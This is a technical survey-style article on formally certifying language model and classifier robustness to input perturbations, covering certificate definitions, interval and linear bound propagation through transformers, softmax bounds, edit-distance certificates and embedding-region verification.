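# Formal certification of language model behaviour under input perturbations

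## What a certificate states

A certificate is a proved statement that a specific model has a specific property over a defined set or distribution of inputs. The idea comes from formal verification, in which engineers prove that a chip, program or network protocol meets its requirements instead of only testing it. For a language model, the requirement is usually that the answer stays stable when the prompt changes in a way that shouldn't matter, such as a synonym, a typing error or an irrelevant paragraph. Benchmarks and simulated attacks test some of these altered prompts, while a certificate also covers those that nobody has tested.

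The usefulness of a certificate depends on the exact wording of its claim, and understanding that wording requires knowing how a model produces an answer.

### From prompt to response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of some ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes one score $z_v$, called a logit, for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

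$$P(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, and one such computation is a forward pass. Its result is a whole probability distribution and not a word, a point on which Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, insists. A separate rule picks the next token, the program appends it to the text, and the network runs again, until it produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a complete response $y = y_1 \dots y_n$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product with one factor per forward pass:

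$$\mu_x(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The simplest rule, greedy choice, always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The temperature, $T$, adjusts these probabilities before the draw by replacing each $z_v$ with $z_v/T$, which sharpens them when $T$ is below 1 and flattens them when it is above 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 0.5 these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at temperature 2 about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Many services also discard unlikely tokens before the draw, keeping only the $k$ most probable ones (top-$k$) or the smallest group whose total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9 (top-$p$).

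The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model under plain sampling can produce any finite string of tokens in response to any prompt. Nobody can prove that such a model will never produce a bad response, such as a leaked password. Certificates for generated text therefore cover only the greedy response, bound the probability of a bad response, or cover a larger system with a component that blocks bad responses. A classifier avoids this problem because it gives a text one score for each of a few labels, such as "positive" and "negative", and returns the label with the highest score.

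### The four parts

Every certificate has to state which system and inputs it covers, what property the output must have, and how strong the guarantee is. The inputs and the property together form the specification.

A certificate applies to a whole system, which includes more than the network's weights. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' responses, counts a system as fixed only if four things stay the same between certification and use: the weights, the decoding procedure, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the distribution of prompts. A change that alters the certified distribution requires a new computation. Sampling temperature matters too. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the probability that a model's response to one prompt has a given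 property. Its definition uses the model's raw probabilities, which correspond to temperature 1, so a service that samples at 0.7 has different probabilities from those certified. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over many randomly altered copies of the input, and its guarantee applies to the voting system, not to the language model inside it. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) raises this objection and also objects to the amount of computation the extra copies require.

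Greedy choice can still produce different outputs from the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a Qwen model gave 80 different completions when asked the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". They differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size varies with the load, and the batch size changes the order of additions inside the network, which changes the rounding. Rewriting the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the rounding made all 1,000 completions identical. A proof about the mathematical function "network plus greedy choice" therefore does not automatically apply to the service that a customer uses.

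For a classifier, the property is normally that the correct label keeps the highest score. In *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, Li, Xie and Li (2020) express this as a margin, the score of the correct label minus the score of any other label, which must stay above zero for every permitted input. The property has to include correctness because a network that labels every film review "positive" never changes its answer, and could be certified as stable on any review. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model answers correctly and provably continues to answer correctly under the perturbation.

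Generated text doesn't come from a short list of labels, so the certificate relies on an oracle, a program that takes the response and returns yes or no. Wadhwa and colleagues require only that the oracle be deterministic and use only the response as input. It may search for a string, analyse code for security holes, or be another language model acting as judge. The guarantee applies only to the oracle's answer, so if a toxicity detector misses an insult, a response can pass the certificate and still contain the insult.

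### Which changes to the input

Word substitution exchanges words for similar ones and leaves their number and order alone. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, give each position $i$ of a text $x$ a list $S(x,i)$ of permitted words, the original among them. The perturbation set, which contains all the altered versions that the certificate covers, is then

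$$B(x) = \{x' : x'_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for every } i\}$$

They built the lists from nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors that keeps antonyms far apart, and used a language model to remove replacements that would read as nonsense. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, also worked with synonyms, as well as typing errors that replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. The proof takes the lists as given, so whoever draws them up has to judge whether each replacement preserves the meaning.

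Insertion and deletion change the length of the text, so they cannot be described position by position, since one word added at the front shifts all the others. Inserting a single token from a vocabulary of 50,000 anywhere in a 20-token prompt yields about a million versions, and deleting any selection of words from a 20-word sentence yields up to $2^{20}$, also about a million. Attacks that append a string to a harmful request to get past a model's safety training are insertions at the end.

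Other changes are made to embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a network receives for each word or sentence, rather than to the text. A verifier can take as its inputs the region of all vectors within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes a search for the largest $\varepsilon$ at which the answer provably holds, and argues that this removes the worry about synonym attacks within the region. The guarantee covers only synonyms whose vectors lie inside the region. Usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in the region correspond to valid sentences, as Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) point out in *NLP verification*.

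Larger changes add whole passages to the prompt. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024), in *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, ask a model questions that it can answer from supplied passages, then add a distracting passage on a related subject, shuffle the order and refer to people or things by alternative names. They sample prompts from a distribution, which sets how likely each version is, rather than trying to cover every version. A prompt distribution can also describe hostile prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, drew random prefixes from strings of arbitrary tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safety training) and jailbreaks shifted slightly in embedding space. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) treats milder changes, which are random and neutral in meaning.

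### Every input, or most inputs

Write $M(x')$ for the output of the system on an altered input $x'$, and $\varphi$ for the property. A worst-case certificate has the form

$$\text{for every } x' \in B(x): \quad \varphi(M(x')) \text{ holds}$$

and a statistical certificate, over a prompt distribution $D$, has the form

$$\Pr_{x' \sim D}\big[\varphi(M(x')) \text{ holds}\big] \ge p \quad \text{with confidence } 1-\delta$$

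In the statistical form, the share $p$ is how often the model behaves well on prompts from $D$, and the confidence $1-\delta$ describes how reliable the estimate of that share from a sample is. At 95% confidence, the method gives a false bound in at most one case out of twenty. If the model samples its responses, the probability in the formula usually covers the random choice of response as well as the choice of prompt.

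Take a film review of 20 words that a classifier correctly labels "positive", and allow five synonyms for each word. Every position then has six options, the original and five replacements, so the review has

$$6^{20} = 3{,}656{,}158{,}440{,}062{,}976 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15}$$

versions. A machine that checked a million of them per second would need about 116 years. Most of this number comes from letting all the words change at once. If at most one word may change, there are 101 versions including the original; with two there are 4,851, and with three 147,351, which a computer can simply run through. Huang and colleagues give a real case of this kind, a sentence of a few words with 2,951 versions under up to three keyboard slips. Full-length texts are another matter. The film reviews in the standard IMDB collection have a median of $10^{31}$ versions under the lists that Jia and colleagues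 used, and the largest has $10^{271}$.

A worst-case proof has to cover all these versions without checking each one. Jia and colleagues enclose the set in a larger one that is easier to calculate with, then use interval arithmetic to carry upper and lower limits through the network. If even the worst result in the larger set gives the right label, so does every version of the review. A failure in the larger set does not show that any version is mislabelled, because the failing point may not correspond to a version of the review.

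A statistical certificate for the same review takes much less work. The tester draws 1,000 versions at random, each equally likely, and runs the classifier on them. If it labels them all correctly, a standard confidence interval shows, with 95% confidence, that it labels at least 99.7% of all the versions correctly. The other 0.3% could still include about 11 trillion wrongly labelled reviews. These hardly matter to a user whose wording varies by accident, but they matter a great deal if an attacker is searching for a failure, because the attacker needs only one and does not draw at random.

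Worst-case certificates have the opposite weakness. One bad version among $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ rules out the certificate, and Chaudhary, Jain and Singh argue that such failures are so easy to construct for large generative models that the answer to a yes-or-no certificate would nearly always be "no". A bound on the frequency of failure at least distinguishes a model that fails on one prompt in a thousand from one that fails on half of them. This argument is good for broad prompt distributions but weaker for a narrow specification, such as three synonyms in one sentence, where a "yes" is achievable and gives a stronger guarantee than any percentage.

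### Soundness, completeness and access

A verifier, the program that looks for the proof, can return a proof, a counterexample or neither. It is sound if it never certifies a property that does not hold. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches an answer, so that failure to certify means a counterexample exists. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a sound verifier as one that misses no violations but may raise false alarms, and a complete verifier as one that raises no false alarms. Completeness takes a lot of computation, and most verifiers for large networks are incomplete. When an incomplete verifier returns "not certified", the model may violate the property, or the method may have been too coarse to prove the property.

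Sources disagree about whether verifiers based on sampling are sound. The definition in Li, Xie and Li's survey includes probabilistic verifiers, which must refuse to certify a non-robust input with a preset probability such as 99.9%. Casadio and colleagues hold that such a verifier is not sound, because it occasionally certifies something false. Wadhwa and colleagues use "sound" to describe the sampling method they compare with their own. Readers therefore learn little from the word about a statistical method unless a confidence level is given with it.

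Verifiers also differ in how much access to the model they need. A white-box method uses the weights to trace the computation inside the network. A black-box method uses only prompts and responses, so it can be applied to commercial models whose weights are secret. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, a programming language for writing specifications, argue that white-box methods suit today's models badly because they do not scale, lose too much precision through the network, and require a new verifier for every new architecture. The search in *BEAVER* falls between the two, since it needs the full list of next-token probabilities but not the weights. "White-box" can also describe an attacker who knows the weights. A worst-case certificate holds against that attacker too, because it covers every input in the set, however the attacker chose it.

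### From image classifiers to generated text

The earliest work concerned images and control systems. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, exhaustively searched a small neighbourhood of a picture, layer by layer, for changes that would alter its label. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could prove properties of networks for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Work on text followed in May 2019 with *POPQORN*, which gave certified bounds for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, and applied them to single words in a question-classification task. The two word-substitution papers, by Jia and colleagues and by the DeepMind group of Huang and Stanforth, appeared that September. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, extended the method to the transformer,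 the architecture behind current language models, but only for sentiment classification. Certificates for models that write text followed from 2024 and mostly used other methods: sampling from prompt distributions, bounds on how likely a model is to stray from its assigned subject in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, and the search through possible responses in *BEAVER*. Proofs through the layers have stayed closer to classification, and the 2026 work on ReLU-catalyzed refinement still covers only encoders, the kind of transformer that classifies a text and does not continue it.

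## Proofs that follow a perturbation through the network

The most direct way to prove a worst-case certificate is to work out, in a single calculation, every output the network could give on the perturbation set. A verifier first encloses all the altered inputs in a region with a simple shape. It then computes, for each layer in turn, a region that contains every value the layer can produce from the previous region. The proof succeeds if the margin of the correct label is positive everywhere in the final region.

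This method, called bound propagation, is sound and white-box, but nearly all its forms are incomplete. The forms differ mainly in the shape of the region they use to enclose the values each layer can produce. A closer-fitting shape takes longer to compute but makes proofs possible for deeper networks.

### Boxes

The simplest shape is a box, which gives each number in the network its own interval. For text, Jia and colleagues built the first box from the lists of permitted words. If $\phi(w)_j$ is the $j$-th number in the vector for word $w$, the interval for that number at position $i$ runs from the smallest to the largest value among the permitted words:

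$$l_j = \min_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_j = \max_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j$$

A linear layer computes sums of the form $y = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$ with fixed weights $w_i$. The sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight sits at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight at its upper limit:

$$\underline{y} = \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i l_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i u_i + b, \qquad \overline{y} = \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i u_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i l_i + b$$

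Between linear layers, many networks apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so it maps the interval $[l, u]$ to $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$. This rule and the one for linear layers are enough to bound the outputs of a plain feed-forward network.

A one-word text may be "good", "great" or "fine", whose vectors are (0.8, 0.4), (1.0, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2). The box around them is [0.6, 1.0] by [0.1, 0.4]. If the margin in favour of "positive" is $2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5$, the rule gives a lower limit of $1.2 - 0.4 - 0.5 = 0.3$, so the proof succeeds. The true minimum over the three words is 0.5, for "fine". The limit is lower because it comes from the corner (0.6, 0.4), which is not the vector of any word. If the constant were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the lower limit would be −0.1 and the verifier would return "not certified", although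 all three words would still get the right label.

### Networks trained for the proof

Interval bound propagation came from work on images. Jia and colleagues applied it to text in 2019 and found that it could prove almost nothing about a normally trained network. They tested sentiment classification on 1,000 IMDB film reviews, allowing up to eight substitutes for each word. For a convolutional network, which slides a small window along the text, they could certify only 0.1% of the reviews. A genetic attack, which mutates and recombines altered reviews in search of an error, showed that the network really was fragile, leaving it correct on only 7.9%.

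Their answer was to train the network so that the proof would work. Interval arithmetic gives an upper limit $u^{\text{final}}$ on the training loss over all substitutions, and they minimised a mixture of this limit and the ordinary loss $f$:

$$(1-\kappa)\, f + \kappa\, u^{\text{final}}$$

Training started with tiny boxes that grew to full size as it went on. Starting at full size lowered certified accuracy by 5 points. A trainable layer also rearranged the word vectors so that substitutes would fit neatly into a box. Without this layer, or with the box drawn before it, no convolutional network scored above 52.2% on the development set.

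The resulting network had a certified accuracy of 74.2%, and the genetic attack reduced its accuracy only to 75.0%, so the bounds were nearly tight. Adding random substitutions to the training data instead gave 35.2% accuracy under attack and a certified accuracy of 0.3%, so that network's true robustness could lie anywhere between the two. Certified training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81% and made each pass through the training data two to four times slower. After training, certifying the 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

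Giving all interchangeable words the same vector would make the guarantee automatic, but Jia and colleagues found that chains of neighbours would then merge 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary into one class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Keeping track of dependence

Boxes become loose because they don't record which quantities vary together. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie in [−1, 1]. Then $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ each lie in [−2, 2], and adding these two intervals gives [−4, 4]. But the two expressions sum to $2x_1$, which lies in [−2, 2]. The interval calculation combines the largest value of the first expression, which needs $x_2 = 1$, with the largest value of the second, which needs $x_2 = -1$.

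The error compounds when a step is repeated. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, describe a system whose state is a pair of numbers. Each step rotates the state by 45 degrees, shrinks it to about 85% of its length, and adds an input of size at most $\varepsilon$. The true state never gets further than about $4.7\varepsilon$ from zero. But each rotated box has to be enclosed in a larger upright box, so the computed box grows by a factor of about 1.2 per step. After 50 steps it extends about $22{,}700\varepsilon$ in each direction.

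Linear bounds repair much of this. CROWN, a verifier from 2018, stores for each neuron two linear functions of the layer before, one that stays below the neuron's value and one that stays above it. For a linear layer both are simply the layer itself. For a ReLU whose input ranges over $[l,u]$ with $l < 0 < u$, they are

$$\alpha x \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

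To bound the final margin, CROWN works backwards. It replaces each neuron by its linear bound in terms of the previous layer, using the lower function where the coefficient is positive and the upper one where it is negative, until only the network's inputs remain. Terms that cancel do so before any interval enters the calculation, so the example above comes out as $2x_1$ and the answer is exact. The last step is a formula. If the inputs may lie anywhere within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$, measured in the $\ell_p$ norm, the minimum of $w \cdot x + b$ is

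$$w \cdot x_0 + b - \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_q, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1$$

Zonotopes keep the dependence in another way, by representing every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, $c + g_1 e_1 + g_2 e_2 + \dots$, where each $e_k$ ranges over [−1, 1]. With $x_1 = e_1$ and $x_2 = e_2$, the two expressions are $e_1 + e_2$ and $e_1 - e_2$, which add up to $2e_1$. Linear layers are therefore handled exactly, and each nonlinear function adds a new noise term to cover its approximation error. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues built the verifier DeepZ on this idea for feed-forward and convolutional networks.

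Both methods still lose precision on nonlinear functions. If we apply a ReLU to each of the two expressions before adding them, the true maximum is 2. Intervals give an upper bound of 4, while CROWN and a standard zonotope both give 3. The zonotope's lower bound is −1, which is looser than the correct bound of 0 that intervals give.

### Products in attention

The rules so far do not cover the attention layers in a transformer. For each token, an attention layer computes a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is the scaled inner product $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The softmax turns the scores for each token $i$ into weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to one, and the output for token $i$ is the weighted average $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$.

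In a linear layer only one factor of each product varies, because the weights are fixed. In attention both factors depend on the altered text. When Shi and colleagues wrote the first verifier for transformers in 2020, they therefore needed linear bounds for a product $xy$ with $x$ in $[l_x,u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y,u_y]$. These follow from a simple observation. Neither $x - l_x$ nor $y - l_y$ can be negative, so their product cannot be either, and multiplying out gives

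$$xy \;\ge\; l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y$$

The same argument with $x - l_x$ and $u_y - y$ gives the upper bound $xy \le u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y$. If both variables lie in [0, 1], the two bounds become $0 \le xy \le x$. At the midpoint, the true product is 0.25 and the bounds are 0 and 0.5.

The other difficulty is that every output position depends on every input position, so a fully backward calculation has to follow all these connections. Shi and colleagues calculated forwards through the attention layers and backwards through the rest, which reduced the computation in the backward part by a factor equal to the length of the text. They perturbed the vectors of chosen words within a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ and looked for the largest $\varepsilon$ at which they could prove the sentiment label would not change. The radii they certified were much larger than those from interval bounds, and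 were smaller for words that mattered more to the sentiment.

In *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) brought zonotopes to transformers with a system called DeepT. They extended the zonotope to perturbations measured in the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms and derived rules for inner products and the softmax. They reported certified radii 28 times larger on average than those of the best earlier method. DeepT was also the first system to certify transformers on long texts in which every word may change to any of its synonyms. Checking all the combinations would have taken 100 to 1,000 times longer. The synonym result matters more to users because it concerns real sentences.

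The size of DeepT's improvement over the work of Shi and colleagues is open to dispute. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, write that DeepT is more efficient than the 2020 backward method but does not prove more. This is compatible with the 28-fold gain if that gain is over the quicker version, which mixes forward and backward steps.

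Recent work revisits the product bound. The factors $u_x - x$ and $u_y - y$ give a second lower plane, $u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y$, which is equally valid and tighter in the opposite corner. There is also a second upper plane. Shi and colleagues always used the same plane from each pair, because its average gap to $xy$ is the smallest possible. Huang, Wei and colleagues argue that the average gap is the wrong target, because whether a proof succeeds depends on the worst input. They mix the two planes in each pair in a proportion $\alpha$, which keeps the bound valid, and adjust every $\alpha$ in the network by gradient descent to maximise the final margin. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* derives the same family of planes by writing the tighter of the two bounds with a ReLU and then applying the known linear bounds for ReLU.

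In tests by Huang, Wei and colleagues, the adjustable planes certified a larger radius than the fixed ones in more than 85% of cases. The gains were modest, about 9% for a three-layer network on Yelp restaurant and business reviews. One check of a three-layer network took up to 100 seconds, instead of 21 with the fixed planes.

### The softmax

Suppose a token attends to two tokens, and the verifier has shown that both scores lie in [0, 1]. How small can the first weight be? The weight is

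$$a_1 = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}}$$

The weight is smallest when $s_1 = 0$ and $s_2 = 1$, which gives $1/(1+e) \approx 0.269$. Naive interval division bounds the numerator and denominator separately. The numerator lies in $[1, e]$ and the denominator in $[2, 2e]$, so the lower limit is $1/(2e) \approx 0.184$. The upper limit is $e/2 \approx 1.36$, although the weight cannot exceed one. As in the previous examples, the error arises because $s_1$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and the calculation uses a different value for it in each.

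Jia and colleagues had already avoided this for a single weight, with a formula that gives exactly 0.269. But a network uses the weights to average values, and bounding each weight separately ignores the constraint that they add up to one. If the two tokens carry the values 10 and 11, their weighted average must be at least 10, but using the lower limit of 0.269 for both weights gives a bound of about 5.65. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) tightened the bounds on the softmax and certified more images in small attention networks than the earlier linear bounds did, but it did not solve the averaging problem exactly.

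An exact solution appeared in May 2026. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, consider $K$ tokens with values $c_1 \le c_2 \le \dots \le c_K$ and a score interval $[\ell_j, u_j]$ for each. They ask for the smallest possible weighted average. Changing a single score moves the average steadily in one direction, towards that token's value or away from it, so the minimum always has every score at one end of its interval. That leaves $2^K$ combinations. The lowest average puts as much weight as possible on the cheap tokens and as little as possible on the dear ones, so with the values in order only the $K+1$ cut-off points between the two groups need checking:

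$$\min_{0 \le m \le K} \; \frac{\sum_{j \le m} c_j e^{u_j} + \sum_{j > m} c_j e^{\ell_j}}{\sum_{j \le m} e^{u_j} + \sum_{j > m} e^{\ell_j}}$$

In the two-token case, the three candidates are 10.5, 10.27 and 10.5, so the minimum is 10.27. For 49 tokens, there are 50 candidates instead of about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$. The paper also proves that no sound method can get a better bound from the score intervals alone.

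The test networks were image classifiers that cut a picture into patches and treat the patches as tokens. The clearest gain was on a 16-token network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, when each pixel could change by up to 0.03. CROWN certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images, and the version with the exact softmax bound certified 77.8%. With 49 tokens, the share rose from 46.5% to 92.5%. With all ten digits, the share for the 16-token network rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

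On a series of artificial attention problems, the method's certified share fell as sequences grew longer, from 18.0% at 4 tokens to 5.3% at 8, 0.7% at 16, and zero at 32, 64 and 128. The older convex bounds reached zero at 16 tokens. At 32 tokens, the strongest attacks still left an average margin of about +0.07, while the proved lower bound averaged −0.47. Some of these failures therefore probably come from loose bounds in the verifier rather than from the model.

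The remaining looseness comes from information the verifier discards before reaching the softmax. The score intervals leave out correlations between scores, and also the link between a token's score and its value, which change together when the token changes. The method also finds the worst case for each row of attention separately, although there may be no single input that produces them all. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested only networks with one attention block, whereas language models stack dozens and process thousands of tokens.

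Solving for the exact worst case avoids looseness altogether, but it works only on very small networks of a special kind. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) did this for transformers that use sparsemax, a substitute for softmax that an exact solver can handle, and applied it to a lane-departure warning for cars.

### Inserted and deleted characters

The methods above follow the text position by position, so they cannot handle an inserted letter. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, follow a single number through the network instead of a region. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. If one such edit can change the margin by at most $G$, then a text $S$ with margin $g(S)$ keeps its label for at least

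$$\left\lfloor \frac{g(S)}{G} \right\rfloor$$

edits, apart from the borderline case in which the margin falls to exactly zero. The number $G$ is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast an output can change with the input. They compute one for each layer, using a version of edit distance that works on sequences of vectors, and multiply them together. The proof then takes a single forward pass.

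This method also requires the network to be specially trained. A normally trained classifier of short film-review sentences had 87.2% accuracy and a $G$ of 129, and none of its answers could be certified. Dividing each layer's output by its own constant during training keeps $G$ at or below 1. With this change, accuracy fell to 66.6%, and 7.2% of answers were certified against one edit.

The Lipschitz method worked better on AG-News, a set of news stories sorted by topic. The classifier labelled 74.80% of the original texts correctly, and the method certified 38.80% against one edit and 13.93% against two. Checking every one-edit version, up to 85,686 for a single text, showed that 62.07% of the texts were robust to one edit. The Lipschitz method therefore misses more than a third of the robust texts, but it takes about a hundredth of a second per text, while the exhaustive check takes 29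 seconds and was too slow to run for two edits. An adapted interval method was as slow as the exhaustive check and certified 29.10% against one edit, although it certified far more than the Lipschitz method on IMDB reviews.

These classifiers have one convolutional layer and read individual characters. The paper gives two reasons why the method is difficult to extend to a transformer. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, and a single edit can change how a tokenizer splits a whole word.

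### Contexts of any length

A verifier that lays out a text position by position has to do more work for a longer text, and no finite calculation of that kind covers a context of unlimited length. Recurrent models offer a way round this, because they compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size. Xie and Alanwar study models such as Mamba, in which each number $h$ in the state follows the rule

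$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad 0 \le a_t < 1$$

Each token shrinks the old value by a factor $a_t$ and adds a new term $u_t$. No rotation mixes the numbers, so boxes lose no precision between steps beyond what they lost in computing $a_t$ and $u_t$. The box also stops growing. If the factor is fixed at 0.9 and each new term is uncertain by 0.01, the uncertainty in the state never exceeds $0.01/(1-0.9) = 0.1$, however long the text is.

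From this they derive a certificate for a film review that follows any number of copies of a block of neutral text, with synonym substitutions allowed in both. After special training, a small model of this type classified 83.7% of unaltered reviews correctly, and the certificate held for 72.2% of reviews regardless of the number of copies. The training limited the model's memory span, and after 4,096 further neutral words the model retained no detectable trace of the review. A model that forgets quickly is easier to protect from a long preamble but less useful for long documents. For Mamba, a broader certificate covering any text composed from a given set of tokens held for 85.5% of reviews when the set had one token and for none when it had eight.

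The bounds are much worse for older recurrent designs, in which the state feeds back into the factors. For GRU and LSTM networks, boxes could not certify anything about a change 128 or more tokens before the end. CROWN still gave informative bounds 64 tokens from the end, where boxes had already failed, but took nearly three minutes per bound. All the models had two layers of width 64.

### Depth and the largest models

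The bounds get looser with depth because each layer starts from the enlarged region that the previous one produced, and the approximations get worse as the region widens. For a product $xy$, the average gap between the true value and the best linear bound is a quarter of the product of the two interval widths, so doubling both widths quadruples the gap. Attention also spreads a change across the text. Huang, Wei and colleagues observe that, from the second layer on, altering one token disturbs every position.

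Interval bounds are the first to fail as the network's computation gets longer. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* already noted that the bounds can get looser over the long computations of an LSTM, whose certified accuracy was 63.0%, compared with 74.2% for the convolutional network. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried intervals on BERT, a widely used transformer for classifying text, and got no usable result because the bounds grow exponentially with the number of layers.

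Linear bounds decline more slowly. Huang, Wei and colleagues measured the average radius, in the $\ell_2$ norm, within which one word's vector could move without changing the label:

| Layers | Yelp, fixed planes (Shi and colleagues) | Yelp, adjustable planes | SST, fixed planes (Shi and colleagues) | SST, adjustable planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.307 | 0.323 | 0.466 | 0.468 |
| 2 | 0.211 | 0.221 | 0.329 | 0.336 |
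| 3 | 0.130 | 0.142 | 0.271 | 0.279 |

SST is a collection of film-review sentences. The radii fall by roughly 40 to 60% from one layer to three. These figures alone don't show whether the bounds are loose or the deeper networks really are more sensitive. The experiments on ReLU-catalyzed refinement give better evidence because they compared two sets of bounds on the same networks. The adjustable planes gave about the same radii as the fixed ones with one layer, but radii up to 3.6 times larger with six. The fixed planes must therefore have lost much more precision in the deeper networks, and the adjustable planes may be losing some as well.

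Those experiments also appear to include the largest language models for which a proof of this kind has succeeded. One is a six-layer encoder of width 512, with roughly nine million weights outside its word vectors. Another is TinyBERT, a compact pretrained encoder with four layers of width 312. In both cases, the proof shows that a sentence's sentiment label stays the same when one word's vector moves slightly.

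Verification is less advanced for models that write text. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) proves that a one-layer version of the architecture used in chatbots is equivalent to a two-layer recurrent network, so verifiers written for recurrent networks can be used on it. But current chatbots have dozens of layers and billions of weights, and Wadhwa and colleagues report that researchers generally consider sound verification at that scale infeasible.

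## Proofs about regions of the model's internal representations

Proofs that cover every layer have so far succeeded only on encoders with a few million weights. For larger networks, a verifier can skip most of the computation by starting near the end. The researcher runs the encoder normally on known sentences, defines a region around the resulting embeddings, and proves that the small classifier on top gives the right label everywhere in that region. The proof doesn't include the encoder, so a larger encoder doesn't make it harder. However, the specification is then a set of vectors rather than a set of texts, and the researcher still has to find out which sentences have embeddings inside it.

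### Boxes drawn around altered sentences

Casadio and colleagues applied this approach to two kinds of query that a chatbot should always recognise: questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and requests for medical advice. An encoder with 22 million weights turned each sentence into a vector, and a small network with 30 inputs classified it.

The simplest region is a cube that extends a distance $\varepsilon$ from the sentence's embedding in both directions along each coordinate. A cube takes no account of meaning, so they also built boxes from versions of each sentence altered by typing errors, dropped or reordered words, and rewrites by a language model. As with the boxes around lists of permitted words, each coordinate runs from the smallest to the largest value, here among the embeddings of the original sentence and its altered versions.

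An upright box fits badly around points that lie along a diagonal, so they first rotate the axes to match the directions in which the embeddings vary most. The rotation comes from *ANTONIO* (2023), an earlier paper on the group's software for generating verification problems.

They then measured how many regions they could prove correct and how many newly altered versions of the training sentences had embeddings inside the regions. The table gives the results for a normally trained classifier and an incomplete verifier.

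| Region | Medical: regions proved | Medical: altered sentences inside | Robot: regions proved | Robot: altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large box | 0% | 37.13% | 0% | 50.91% |
| Cubes, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 5.00% | 28.49% | 0% | 38.47% |
| Cubes, $\varepsilon = 0.005$ | 97.86% | 0.09% | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Boxes around altered sentences | 50.09% | 28.74% | 1.80% | 47.67% |

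The smallest cubes have the best proof rate but are nearly useless, since only 10 of 11,209 altered medical queries fell inside one. Boxes around altered sentences do better than cubes of similar volume, although the proof rate for robot questions stayed very low. A complete verifier raised the robot rate from 1.80% to 11.69%. Training the classifier on the worst point in each box raised it further, to 45.12%, and brought the medical rate to 82.24%, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Adding the altered sentences to the training data did not have this effect, and it lowered the proof rate for medical queries, probably because the sentences occupy only a few points in each box, while the proof requires the right label at every point.

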